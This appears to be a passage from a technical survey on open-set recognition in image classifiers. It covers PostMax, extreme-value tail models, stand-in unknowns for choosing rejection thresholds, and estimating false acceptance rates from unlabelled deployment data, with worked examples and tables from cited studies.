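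### PostMax

PostMax, which Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, needs no tail size. It works with a network that developers have already trained:

1. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, divide the largest logit by the feature norm, which is the length of the image's feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features).
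2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to all these ratios.
3. For a new image, calculate the same ratio and find the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it.
4. Reject the image if this share is below a threshold.

The fit uses no unknown images. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues do use stand-in unknowns to choose the threshold in step 4.

They divide by the feature norm because large networks trained on ImageNet generally gave unknown images larger norms than known ones. Earlier studies of small datasets, such as handwritten digits, had found the opposite. In one illustration, they compared 20 known images of a single class with unknown images that the network had assigned to that class, 20 from each of five collections. The norm averaged 3.48 for the known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown collections. The ratio averaged 2.64 for the known images and between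 1.49 and 1.84 for the unknown collections.

The paper's explanation is that unknown images activate many features that the class normally doesn't use. These features can produce a high logit, but they also lengthen the feature vector. A logit is mainly a weighted sum of the features, so dividing it by the vector's norm removes the effect of length, and the ratio mainly reflects how well the pattern of features matches the class. For example, a known image with a logit of 9 and a norm of 3.5 has a ratio of 2.6, while an unknown image with a higher logit of 10 but a norm of 5.5 has a ratio of only 1.8.

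If unknowns have smaller norms, the same division can make detection worse. A known image with a logit of 9 and a norm of 9 has a ratio of 1, while an unknown with a logit of 4 and a norm of 3 has a ratio of 1.3. Known data alone don't show whether unknowns have smaller norms. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that which case applies may depend on the training data and the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

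### What the Pareto curve contributes

Step 3 of PostMax cannot improve the ranking of inputs. A cumulative distribution never decreases, so a higher ratio never gives a lower probability. Rejecting images whose probability is below 0.2 is the same as rejecting those whose ratio is below the value where the distribution reaches 0.2. The step can change the ranking only by creating ties, because it assigns a probability of 0 to every ratio below the start of the fitted distribution and 1 to every ratio above its upper end, if it has one.

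Any real gain in AUROC over the largest logit must therefore come from dividing by the feature norm. The table compares the two scores for Hiera-H, an image network trained on ImageNet.

| Unknown images | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, PostMax | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.88 | 0.96 | 36% | 21% |
| NINCO | 0.79 | 0.87 | 61% | 58% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.80 | 0.95 | 49% | 25% |
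| Places | 0.75 | 0.89 | 61% | 49% |
| SUN | 0.78 | 0.90 | 57% | 46% |
| Textures | 0.86 | 0.93 | 42% | 32% |
| Other ImageNet categories, easy | 0.72 | 0.86 | 64% | 50% |

PostMax's AUROC was also 0.04 to 0.07 higher than that of the largest softmax probability on every collection. The normalisation is a useful change to the score, but in a harder test, which used different known images and unknown ImageNet categories that closely resemble the known ones, PostMax had an AUROC of 0.77 and let through 68% of unknowns at the FPR95 threshold.

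Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the generalized Pareto curve in PostMax turns scores into "theoretically grounded probabilities". This is doubtful, because the theorem behind the curve covers values beyond an extreme cut-off, while PostMax avoids choosing a tail size by fitting the curve to all the correctly classified training examples. A generalized Pareto density also has no peak in the middle of its range, so it cannot match ratios that cluster around a typical value. A threshold of 0.05 on the fitted probability will therefore not necessarily reject 5% of known inputs. Developers who want that rate can apply the conformal rule directly to the ratios of a calibration set.

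Fitting a separate curve to each class or training example can change the ranking. In OpenMax, for example, a distance of 4 may be ordinary for a class whose examples vary widely and extreme for a compact class, and the Weibull curves put distances from both classes on a common scale. Class-specific empirical quantiles could do the same if every class had enough calibration examples.

### Tail models when calibration data are few

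A tail model can go beyond the lowest calibration score, which an empirical quantile cannot do. With 200 calibration examples and a target of 0.1%, for instance, the conformal rule offers only the option of accepting everything. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the k lowest of n scores gives a threshold for any smaller rate α:

threshold = u − (σ/ξ) · [(nα/k)^(−ξ) − 1],

where u is the cut-off at the top of the tail.

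Suppose, as before, that known scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that the tail consists of the 20 lowest of 200 scores. The cut-off is typically about 1.72. A generalized Pareto distribution with σ = 0.55 and ξ = −0.16 matches the average and spread of the scores below this cut-off. For a target of 0.1%, the formula gives a threshold of −0.07, which would reject 0.11% of known inputs.

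This assumes that the developer knows the right shape. With only 20 tail scores, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.19. If the estimate is off by that much in either direction and the average shortfall stays the same, the true false rejection rate ranges from about 0.02% to 0.3%, and the false acceptance rate for far unknowns with mean score 0 ranges from about 71% to 40%. The curve gives a threshold where counting cannot, but the result depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate from 20 scores.

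At a target of 5%, the same curve gives a threshold of 1.36, almost exactly the true quantile. An empirical quantile is usually better here, because about ten of the 200 examples score below it and the conformal rule guarantees the average false rejection rate without assuming a shape for the score distribution. A tail model may smooth out some of the chance variation between calibration sets, but it doesn't provide that guarantee.

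Tail models are harder to fit for rare classes. A developer with only 12 calibration examples for a class might use a tail model to set a threshold that rejects just 1% of its inputs, but the tail would contain only a few scores. Jain and colleagues require at least three different scores for a Weibull fit, which is enough to calculate a curve but not to estimate its shape reliably.

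## Can stand-ins for the unknown classes set the threshold?

Quantiles and tail models can set the false rejection rate, but neither estimates how many unknowns the system will accept. Developers can score stand-in unknowns alongside known examples, try many thresholds, and keep the one with the lowest average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates.

Some developers borrow stand-ins from another dataset. Others use only the known classes, by holding some out of training, reusing inputs the classifier got wrong, pairing inputs with wrong labels, generating synthetic inputs, or treating each known class as unknown relative to the others. These methods all assume that real unknowns will score about as high as the stand-ins, and developers cannot confirm this with known data.

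### How difficulty moves the threshold

A stand-in is easy if it scores far below known inputs and hard if it scores close to them. In the normal distributions used earlier, known inputs have a mean score of 3, and the best threshold is halfway between that and the stand-ins' mean score. The table shows the results when the real unknowns are far (mean 0) or near (mean 2).

| Mean score of stand-ins | Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate, far unknowns | False acceptance rate, near unknowns |
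|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 2.8 | 2.9 | 46% | 0.2% | 18% |

Stand-ins that are harder to tell from known inputs give a stricter threshold. A low threshold rejects nearly all easy stand-ins, and raising it further would mostly reject known inputs. To reject hard stand-ins, the threshold has to rise into the range of known scores. If the stand-ins scored exactly like known inputs, every threshold would have an average error of 50% and the choice would be arbitrary.

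How hard an unknown class is to reject depends on the score, and people may misjudge it by looking at the inputs. Dogs look nothing like trucks to a person, but in the earlier experiment they were hard for a network trained on cars and trucks to reject.

### Known classes held out of training

A developer can leave some known classes out of training and use their examples as unknowns. *Nearest neighbors distance ratio open-set classifier* (Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues, 2016) does this for a classifier that finds the training example nearest to the input, then the nearest example of any other class, and divides the first distance by the second. An input at distance 2 from the nearest cat and 8 from the nearest dog has a ratio of 0.25. An input far from every training example, at distances of 50 and 54, has a ratio of 0.93.

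A low ratio means that the input looks like a known class, so the score is the ratio with its sign reversed. The system rejects inputs whose ratio exceeds a limit, which the researchers choose as follows:

1. Treat half of the training classes as known and the other half as unknown.
2. Give the classifier half of the examples from the classes treated as known.
3. Test it on the remaining examples of those classes and on all examples of the others, trying ten limits between 0.5 and 1.
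4. Keep the limit with the highest average of accuracy on known and unknown examples, then search more finely around it.

The final classifier uses this limit and all the training classes. On six datasets with 12 training classes, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found no significant difference between holding out one class and holding out as many as nine. When they held out none, the classifier accepted more unknowns and did worse on nearly every overall measure. This happens because, as described earlier, tuning only for accuracy on known classes favours accepting everything.

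The good results came partly from the ratio itself, as well as from the choice of threshold. When the researchers tuned a threshold on the plain nearest distance in the same way, the ratio still did better in nearly all comparisons that included unknowns. However, the ratio is also high for an input that lies between two known classes. An input at distances of 4 and 4.4 from those classes has a ratio of 0.91, and the system may reject it even though it belongs to one of them.

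The result of a single split depends on which classes the developer holds out, and rotating the held-out classes reduces this dependence. Suppose a developer has ten animal classes and holds out two at a time, covering them all in five rounds. In each round they train on the other eight classes, then test on separate examples of those eight and on the two held-out classes. The table gives invented false acceptance rates at three thresholds, followed by the averages.

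| Held-out classes | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, horse | 50% | 38% | 26% |
| Dog, duck | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Cow, frog | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Goose, snake | 24% | 14% | 8% |
| Toad, lizard | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| **Mean false acceptance rate** | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| **Mean false rejection rate** | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| **Average of the two** | 18% | 15% | 16% |

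The developer would choose 0.7. At this threshold, the false acceptance rate ranges from 12% to 38% across the rounds, depending on which pair of classes is held out. If the developer held out cats and dogs together, both would probably be easier to reject than if they were held out separately, because neither would have its closest relative among the known classes.

The developer then retrains on all ten classes, which changes the scores. Suppose a known input has a logit of 4 for its own class and 0 for every other. Its largest softmax probability is 0.89 with eight classes but 0.86 with ten, because the two extra classes add to the softmax denominator. With a threshold of 0.87, the classifier would accept the input before retraining and reject it afterwards.

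With the distance ratio, extra classes can increase both errors. The known input at distances of 2 and 8 has a ratio of 0.25, but adding a class at distance 2.5 raises the ratio to 0.8. An unknown at distances of 6 and 6.6 has a ratio of 0.91, but adding a class at distance 3 lowers it to 0.5.

Developers can remove part of this bias by carrying over the false rejection rate instead of the threshold. In the example, they would take the 8% from the rotation and set the final threshold at the 8% quantile of the ten-class classifier's calibration scores. The false rejection rate is then 8% on average, but the false acceptance rate may still differ from the 22% measured with eight classes.

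Holding out classes works best if future unknowns resemble the known classes about as much as the known classes resemble each other. The tests by Mendes Júnior and colleagues meet this condition because they draw known and unknown classes at random from the same dataset. But if all the known classes are animals, holding some of them out doesn't show how the classifier would score teapots. If teapots score lower than the held-out animals did, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be to reject them.

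### Mistakes on known classes

Using the classifier's mistakes as stand-ins avoids retraining. The developer divides a validation set into inputs the classifier labels correctly and inputs it mislabels, then chooses the threshold that best separates their scores. The method assumes that inputs from unknown classes score roughly like known inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, tested this with the largest softmax probability and with a score of their own. Their networks have an extra output c between 0 and 1, called the confidence. During training, the probability p of the correct label becomes

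p′ = c·p + (1 − c).

The loss is −log p′ − λ·log c, where λ sets how heavily low confidence is penalised. If p is 0.6 and c is 0.5, p′ is 0.8. The label part of the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, but the confidence penalty adds 0.69λ, so the total loss falls only if λ is below about 0.42. Training therefore favours a low c on inputs that the network is likely to mislabel.

The known classes came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unknowns were scenes and objects from other collections, and the same threshold applied to all of them. The table shows the average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates.

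| Network | Score | Threshold set on true unknowns | Threshold set on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | Learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | Softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | Learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | Softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | Learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The loss was at most 0.6 percentage points for softmax and between 0.9 and 1.8 points for the learned confidence. On DenseNet, the larger loss made the learned confidence perform worse than softmax. So a score that separates unknowns better can still perform worse when developers have to choose its threshold without examples of the unknown classes.

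The threshold set on mistakes was higher than the best threshold in every test, so it rejected more known inputs and accepted fewer unknowns. One likely reason is that a mislabelled picture of a cat still shares features with the training images, so it tends to score higher than a picture of a kitchen. The comparison also removes mistakes from the known group, which raises that group's average score.

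DeVries and Taylor call mistakes a "conservative proxy" for this reason, but they tested this only on unknowns from other image collections. Near unknowns can score higher than typical mistakes, as the dogs labelled as trucks probably did, and a threshold set on mistakes would accept too many of them.

The method also becomes unreliable when a classifier makes few mistakes. The three networks with learned confidence misclassified 3.5% to 5.4% of 10,000 test images. A developer with 1,000 validation images and a classifier that is wrong on 0.5% of them has only five mistakes to use as stand-ins. Each one changes the estimated false acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, so one or two images can decide the threshold. Those few mistakes may also be unusual, such as photographs with a wrong label.

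A network also has to make mistakes during training to learn confidence. DeVries and Taylor found that when a network classified every training image correctly, it began to give low confidence to easy images. They made the training images harder to classify by cropping and flipping them and masking random patches.

### Images paired with the wrong label

Every known image can also serve as a stand-in when it is paired with a wrong class label. *C2AE* uses a network that compresses an image, then reconstructs it using a class label as a second input. The network learns to reproduce the image when the label is right and to produce a different image when the label is wrong, so a wrong label gives a large reconstruction error. An unknown has no right label, so its error should be large whichever label the network receives.

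After training, each training image supplies one error under its own label and one under a randomly chosen wrong label. The wrong-label errors take the place of errors on unknowns. If an error above τ leads to rejection, the method chooses the τ that minimises

(1 − π) · P(right-label error > τ) + π · P(wrong-label error < τ),

where π is the assumed share of unknowns. It estimates the two probabilities from fitted tails. Because a high error means rejection here, a larger τ is more lax.

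The paper compares the stand-ins with real unknowns on photographs of house numbers, using six digits as known classes and four as unknown. The histograms of errors for the stand-ins and the real unknowns looked similar. In a further test with the faces of 12 known people, performance fell rapidly as more strangers appeared if the network had trained only on correct labels, but stayed fairly stable if training included wrong labels. This test changed both the score and the way of choosing the threshold, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from using stand-ins to set the threshold.

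The procedure tends to make the threshold too lax because it computes each stand-in error from a single wrong label, while in use the system tries every label and keeps the smallest error. Each extra label gives an unknown another chance to be accepted, as happens with a separate threshold for every class. Taking the smallest error over all the wrong labels for each training image would better match how the system is used.

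It is also uncertain how well the underlying score separates known classes from unknown ones. *C2AE* reports an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.748 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.711 and 0.581 for the same method, in a comparison that relies mostly on earlier reproductions under a common set-up.

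### Synthetic unknowns

Developers can also generate inputs that belong to no known class. A simple way is to mix the features of examples from two known classes. If a cat has features (0, 0) and a dog (10, 0), an equal mixture is (5, 0). The method assumes that the space between known classes is empty or contains unknowns. If rabbits are also a known class and lie near (5, 0), the mixture is a known input wrongly labeled as unknown, and using it as a stand-in would raise the threshold. In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler call this the occupation problem and filter out mixtures that overlap a known class.

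They compared such mixtures with real background classes, which are extra classes that the classifier trains on but need not tell apart. In one test, they divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 60 known, 20 background and 20 unknown. They concluded that mixtures are an excellent substitute for background classes. However, they used both to train classifiers and judged the results over a range of thresholds, so the finding doesn't show that mixtures would give the right threshold.

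Koch and colleagues also measured how much a test can overstate the benefit of stand-ins. Using background classes in training improved results by up to 30% when the test unknowns included those same classes, but generally by less when the test unknowns were all absent from training. Likewise, a threshold's error rate on the stand-ins used to set it usually underestimates its error rate on other unknowns.

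Moon and colleagues use synthetic inputs to fix the threshold before training begins. Their method, DIAS, trains the classifier so that its scores fit a chosen cut-off. It uses three kinds of stand-in:

- **Hard:** A second network, called the Copycat, learns to imitate the classifier's internal features for real images. Its imperfect copies are the stand-ins.
- **Moderate:** A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images like those in the training data, supplies whole images.
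- **Easy:** The last part of the Copycat doesn't learn to imitate the classifier, so its features differ more from real ones.

For the easy and moderate stand-ins, the classifier learns to give each of the K known classes the same probability, 1/K. For a hard stand-in, a fraction α of the probability is spread evenly over all classes and the rest goes to the class of the image that the Copycat started from. The largest probability in this target is

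τ = (1 − α) + α/K.

Moon and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives τ = 0.583 for six known classes. Real images of known classes have a target of 1 for their own class, so the classifier should score most of them above τ and most unknowns below it. The threshold they use is τ − 0.05, which is 0.533 with six classes and 0.475 with twenty.

The table compares macro-F1 at this threshold with macro-F1 at the best threshold found by searching. The unknowns were held-out classes or classes from a related collection.

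| Known classes | DIAS threshold | Best threshold found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| House numbers | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10, six classes | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10, four classes, with 10 unknown classes | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10, four classes, with 50 unknown classes | 0.829 | 0.833 |

The threshold lost at most 0.017, even though training included no real unknowns. The method still required some tuning, because Moon and colleagues chose the offset of −0.05 by hand and used it in every experiment. The offset also weakens the explanation for the threshold. With six classes, a classifier that matched its training target exactly would give hard stand-ins a probability of 0.583, so a cut-off of 0.533 would accept them.

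Changing α showed that stand-ins can be too similar to known images to treat as fully unknown. Performance dropped sharply at α = 1, where the classifier had to give equal probabilities to copies whose features lay among those of real known images. It also fell at α = 0, where the classifier treated the copies as ordinary known inputs. Performance was similar across the values in between.

### Boundaries between known classes

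When a classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, the other known classes can stand in for the unknown ones, so no class has to be removed from the training data. For example, a threshold set to accept cats and reject dogs may also reject foxes, an unknown class.

Cardoso, Gama and França (2017), in *Weightless neural networks for open set recognition*, set thresholds this way for a classifier that stores small binary patterns from each class. An input's score for a class is the share of its patterns that the class has stored. The method scores each of the class's own training examples as if that example had not been stored. For each class, it then tries the training examples' scores as thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F1, the per-class measure that macro-F1 averages.

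Suppose four cats score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for the cat class, and one dog scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all four cats and the dog, for an F1 of 0.89. A threshold of 0.7 accepts three cats and no dog, for an F1 of 0.86, so the method sets the threshold at 0.5. If a second dog scores 0.55, the F1 at 0.5 falls to 0.80 and the method sets the threshold at 0.7. Known classes that are hard to tell apart therefore raise each other's thresholds.

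Cardoso and colleagues compared these thresholds, which use other classes, with the 5% quantile of each class's own scores. They used measurements from 50 normal and 117 faulty power transformers, sorted the faults into ten groups, and left some groups out of training. Both kinds of threshold beat all the other methods in the tests with new faults. In three of four settings, one of which had no new kinds of fault, the thresholds that used other classes matched or beat the quantile in most runs. The gain over a plain quantile is neither large nor consistent, and the dataset is small.

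Saito and Saenko's *OVANet* trains a neural network with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. An ordinary classifier picks the most likely class, and that class's yes-or-no classifier then accepts or rejects the label, so its learned boundary acts as the threshold.

Where this boundary falls depends on which other classes the training emphasises. Saito and Saenko give the example of cats, dogs and turtles. If these classes lay on a line, with cats at 0, dogs at 4 and turtles at 20, a boundary halfway between cats and dogs would be at 2, and one halfway between cats and turtles would be at 10. An unknown fox at 3 would fall outside the first boundary but inside the second, so the second would let it be accepted as a cat. Turtles give a lax threshold because they are easy to tell apart from cats.

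When there are many classes, most of them are easy to tell apart from the class of a given image. OVANet therefore updates only two yes-or-no classifiers for each training image: the one for the image's own class and whichever other one gives the image the highest probability. If the cat classifier gives a dog a probability of 0.4 and the turtle classifier gives it 0.01, training updates the dog and cat classifiers but not the turtle classifier.

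The table shows the effect of this choice. In all three tests, the images to be classified came from a different domain than the labelled ones, and both versions of the method also trained on unlabelled images from the new domain.

| Test | Known classes in training | False acceptance rate, all other classes used | False acceptance rate, hardest class only | AUROC, all other classes used | AUROC, hardest class only |
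|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects | 10 | 17.3% | 9.7% | 0.924 | 0.947 |
| Household objects | 20 | 42.0% | 31.6% | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| Photographs, then paintings | 200 | 88.7% | 25.6% | 0.661 | 0.676 |

With 200 known classes, the harder stand-ins lowered the false acceptance rate by 63 percentage points but raised the AUROC by only 0.015. They made the cut-off much stricter while barely improving the ranking of known and unknown images, so the classifier also rejected more known images. Accuracy on known classes, counting rejections as errors, fell from about 50% to about 40%, as inferred from the paper's combined score.

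Saito and Saenko also found that adding known classes improved the rejection of unknown ones or left it unchanged, probably because each class gained closer neighbours. This also matters for thresholds set using held-out classes, because a classifier trained on eight classes may reject unknowns less well than the final one trained on ten.

The method assumes that unknown classes lie outside the boundary between a known class and its nearest known neighbour. If a known class has no close neighbour, its boundary may be too wide. Vignotto and Engelke raised the same objection to the Extreme Value Machine.

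### Combining easy and hard stand-ins

The experiments above used different classifiers, unknowns and measures, so they don't show which stand-in gives the best threshold. Using several kinds seems safer, and there is some evidence that it helps in training. In tests on CIFAR-100 with an openness of 22.5%, Moon and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.723 without stand-ins, 0.725 with easy ones, 0.737 with moderate ones, 0.766 with hard ones and 0.769 with all three kinds. With an openness of 68.4%, the best single kind gave 0.811 and all three gave 0.840.

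Setting a threshold with a mixture, however, also requires choosing the proportions of easy and hard stand-ins. Suppose again that scores have a mean of 3 for known classes, 0 for easy stand-ins and 2 for hard ones, all with standard deviation 1. The table shows the threshold with the lowest average error for each of three mixtures.

| Share of stand-ins that are hard | Threshold | False rejection rate |
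|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.95 | 15% |
| 90% | 2.40 | 27% |

The known data are the same in each row, so the developer's choice of mixture alone nearly quadruples the false rejection rate. A pooled error rate also doesn't show which unknowns the system accepts. With equal numbers of easy and hard stand-ins, the threshold of 1.95 accepts 27% overall, but 3% of the easy ones and 52% of the hard ones. A developer who calculates the two rates separately can decide whether rejecting more near unknowns is worth the extra false rejections.

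## What does unlabelled data from deployment add?

A threshold chosen using stand-ins works well only if the stand-ins score like the real unknowns. Once a classifier is in use or in a trial run, developers can record its inputs, which are a mixture of known inputs and real unknowns. Comparing the scores of this mixture with those of a sample of known inputs can show how the unknowns score, without anyone labelling them.

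### Subtracting the known inputs

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Each new sample contains some species that the program was not trained on, and biologists may have a reasonable estimate of what share of the sample these species make up.

Let A(t) be the share of a group of inputs that score at or above a threshold t, and let π be the share of unknowns. The mixture then satisfies

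A_mixture(t) = (1 − π) · A_known(t) + π · A_unknown(t).

Solving for the last term gives the false acceptance rate:

A_unknown(t) = [A_mixture(t) − (1 − π) · A_known(t)] / π.

The method estimates this rate at every threshold and chooses the lowest threshold at which it is no higher than a target q. (Liu and colleagues use scores that are higher for unusual inputs, so the formulas here are turned round.)

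Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of known classes kept out of training and 1,000 unlabelled photographs from deployment. If 10% of the photographs in deployment show unknown classes, the unlabelled sample should contain about 900 photographs of known classes and 100 of unknown ones.

| Threshold | Accepted, known sample | Expected known photographs accepted in the mixture | Accepted, mixture | Difference | Estimated false acceptance rate |
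|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 980 | 882 | 922 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 950 | 855 | 875 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 810 | 815 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 720 | 722 | 2 | 2% |

With a target of 5%, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.70, which rejects 10% of known photographs. With a poor score, the method could still meet its target, but only by rejecting many more known inputs.

The estimate is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large numbers. At a threshold of 0.70, chance variation in the two samples gives the difference a standard deviation of about 15 photographs, which is about 15 percentage points of the false acceptance rate because there are only 100 unknowns. The estimate can even be negative. The method also picks the lowest threshold whose estimate meets the target, so a chance dip in the estimate at one low threshold is enough to make the chosen threshold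 too low.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

Liu and colleagues prove that the false acceptance rate is at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of the two samples has more than

n = ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

examples. The proof starts from a standard bound on how far any share measured in a sample can lie from the true share. If the measured shares in both samples are within e of the truth at every threshold, the estimated false acceptance rate is within e(2 − π)/π. With π = 10%, the errors in the two samples can therefore grow up to 19-fold. To keep the final error below 4 percentage points, each sample's own error must stay below about 0.2 points.

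For 95% confidence and ε = 0.04, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share of unknowns | Examples needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 12,300 |
| 10% | about 493,000 |
| 1% | about 54 million |

A developer who wants a false acceptance rate of at most 5% would set ε = 0.04 and the target q to 1%. Raising q to 3% would allow a lower threshold and fewer false rejections, but ε would have to fall to 0.02, which quadruples the required sample sizes.

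### What happened with smaller samples

Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with nine measurements per input. Known inputs followed a normal distribution in every measurement, and each unknown input was shifted by three standard deviations in three or four of them. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which is a set of random decision trees, and scored each known example using only trees built without it. They set a target false acceptance rate of 5% and ran each setting 100 times.

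| Share of unknowns | Examples in each sample | Mean false acceptance rate | Rate exceeded in about 5 of 100 runs | Mean false rejection rate | False rejection rate at the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 29.0% | 61% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.2% | 15% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 9.4% | 22% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4.9% | 8% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 4.8% | 11% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
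| 50% | 10,000 | 5.0% | 6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The paper gives the sample sizes its theorem would need to guarantee the result that 95 of the 100 runs achieved, and the fourth column is derived from them. With 100 examples in each sample, the method missed the 5% target on average at every share of unknowns tested except 50%. At a share of 1%, a mixture of 100 examples contains only about one unknown.

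The method needed far less data here than the theorem requires. With 10,000 examples and a share of 10%, the false acceptance rate stayed below about 8% in 95 of the 100 runs. The theorem would guarantee this only with about 862,000 examples.

Liu and colleagues also tried forcing the estimated rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, because the true rate must do so. With 100 examples and a share of 1%, this lowered the mean false acceptance rate from 29% to 7% but raised the false rejection rate from 3% to 51%.

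On six public datasets, the false rejection rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and the share of unknowns. The method came close to its target on three of these datasets and on two image collections. These five were mostly the datasets with the most examples.

### If the share is known only roughly

An upper limit on the share of unknowns is enough for the guarantee. If the developer uses a share π′ that is too high, the subtraction removes too few known inputs and counts the remainder as unknowns. The estimate becomes

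(π/π′) · A_unknown(t) + (1 − π/π′) · A_known(t).

If known inputs pass every threshold at least as often as unknown inputs do, this estimate is never lower than the true false acceptance rate. The chosen threshold is then at least as strict as it needs to be.

Overstating the share of unknowns can greatly increase false rejections. Suppose the developer in the example assumes 11% when the true share is 10%. One in eleven of the supposed unknowns is then a known photograph. Even if the system rejected every real unknown, it would have to accept no more than 55% of known photographs to bring the estimate down to 5%. The one-point error therefore raises the false rejection rate from 10% to at least 45%. On the six datasets, Liu and colleagues found that overstating the share by at most one percentage point increased false rejections by 1 to 34 points, while detection of unknowns improved by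 only 1 to 5 points.

Understating the share is more dangerous. With an assumed share of 8%, the estimate at a threshold of 0.60 is 1 in 80, or about 1%, so the developer would choose that threshold and actually accept 20% of the unknowns. Liu and colleagues suggest getting the share from expert knowledge, earlier data or inspection of a sample, but they had no method for deriving a guaranteed upper limit on it from unlabelled data.

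### If the inputs change

The threshold remains valid if unknowns later become more or less common, because the false acceptance rate is measured only among unknowns. A different kind of unknown makes it invalid. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 1.645 accepts 5% of far unknowns but 64% of near ones. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude adversaries, who could choose unknowns unlike those in the recorded sample.

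Changes in known inputs also cause errors. If the known sample comes from an old camera and a new camera lowers the scores of known photographs in the mixture, the difference left after subtraction will look like evidence about unknowns.

### Learning the density ratio

Liu and colleagues use the mixture to set the threshold and leave the score unchanged. POSCOD, which Franc and colleagues propose in *SCOD*, uses the mixture to improve the score. It estimates g(x), the ratio of unknown to known density that the best rule depends on, and it doesn't require the share of unknowns as an input.

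POSCOD trains a second classifier, using the first network's features, to tell whether an input came from the known sample or the unlabelled one. Suppose both samples are the same size and half of the unlabelled inputs are unknown. An input of a kind that never occurs among unknowns is then twice as common in the known sample as in the unlabelled one, so it came from the known sample with probability 2/3. For samples of equal size, the ratio is

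g(x) = [u(x)/(1 − u(x)) − (1 − π)] / π,

where u(x) is the probability that the input came from the unlabelled sample. If u(x) is 0.8, g(x) is (4 − 0.5)/0.5 = 7, so the input is seven times as common among unknowns. This is the same subtraction as before, applied to single inputs.

A standard two-class classifier uses an S-shaped curve that can rise to 1, but here the probability of the known sample can never exceed 2/3. POSCOD replaces the curve with

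1 / (1 + a + exp(z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the features and training chooses both a and the weights. The highest possible value is 1/(1 + a). With samples of equal size, a should equal 1 − π, so the fitted value also gives an estimate of the share. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, had already proposed learning a similar rule from a mixed sample. Franc and colleagues point out that this earlier work used the standard curve, which is correct only if the unlabelled sample contains nothing but unknowns.

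The new curve is exact if the features of known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with the same shape. Estimating the share of unknown inputs also requires assuming that no part of them is distributed exactly like the known inputs. If a tenth of unknown photographs were indistinguishable from a random draw of known ones, the method would count that tenth as known and underestimate the share.

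Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD in the ImageNet experiments described earlier, using an unlabelled sample in which half the examples came from unknown classes. The table uses the same average error measure as before, and its last three columns show results for combining the estimated ratio with the largest softmax probability.

| Unknown images | Largest softmax probability alone | Ratio from labelled unknowns | Ratio from the mixture, standard curve | POSCOD |
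|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related ImageNet categories | 17.47% | 6.10% | 7.28% | 6.37% |
| NINCO | 13.59% | 8.05% | 8.83% | 7.44% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 9.35% | 4.35% | 5.15% | 4.16% |
| Textures | 12.15% | 4.48% | 5.33% | 4.38% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05% | 7.37% | 7.22% | 6.48% |

POSCOD matched or beat the ratio learned from labelled unknowns on four of the five collections, so the lack of labels did little harm. However, the unlabelled sample and the test data came from the same collection each time, so the gains apply to kinds of unknowns that have already appeared in use.

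POSCOD's final threshold is still a quantile of the scores of known-class examples. This controls the false rejection rate, but unlike the subtraction method, POSCOD has no target for false acceptances.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors keep learning after deployment. They store the inputs that look most like unknowns in a memory bank and give a lower score to new inputs that resemble the stored ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that if a detector stores a fixed fraction of every batch, it will store the most unusual known inputs when a batch contains no unknowns. Similar known inputs then score lower, which makes them more likely to be stored next.

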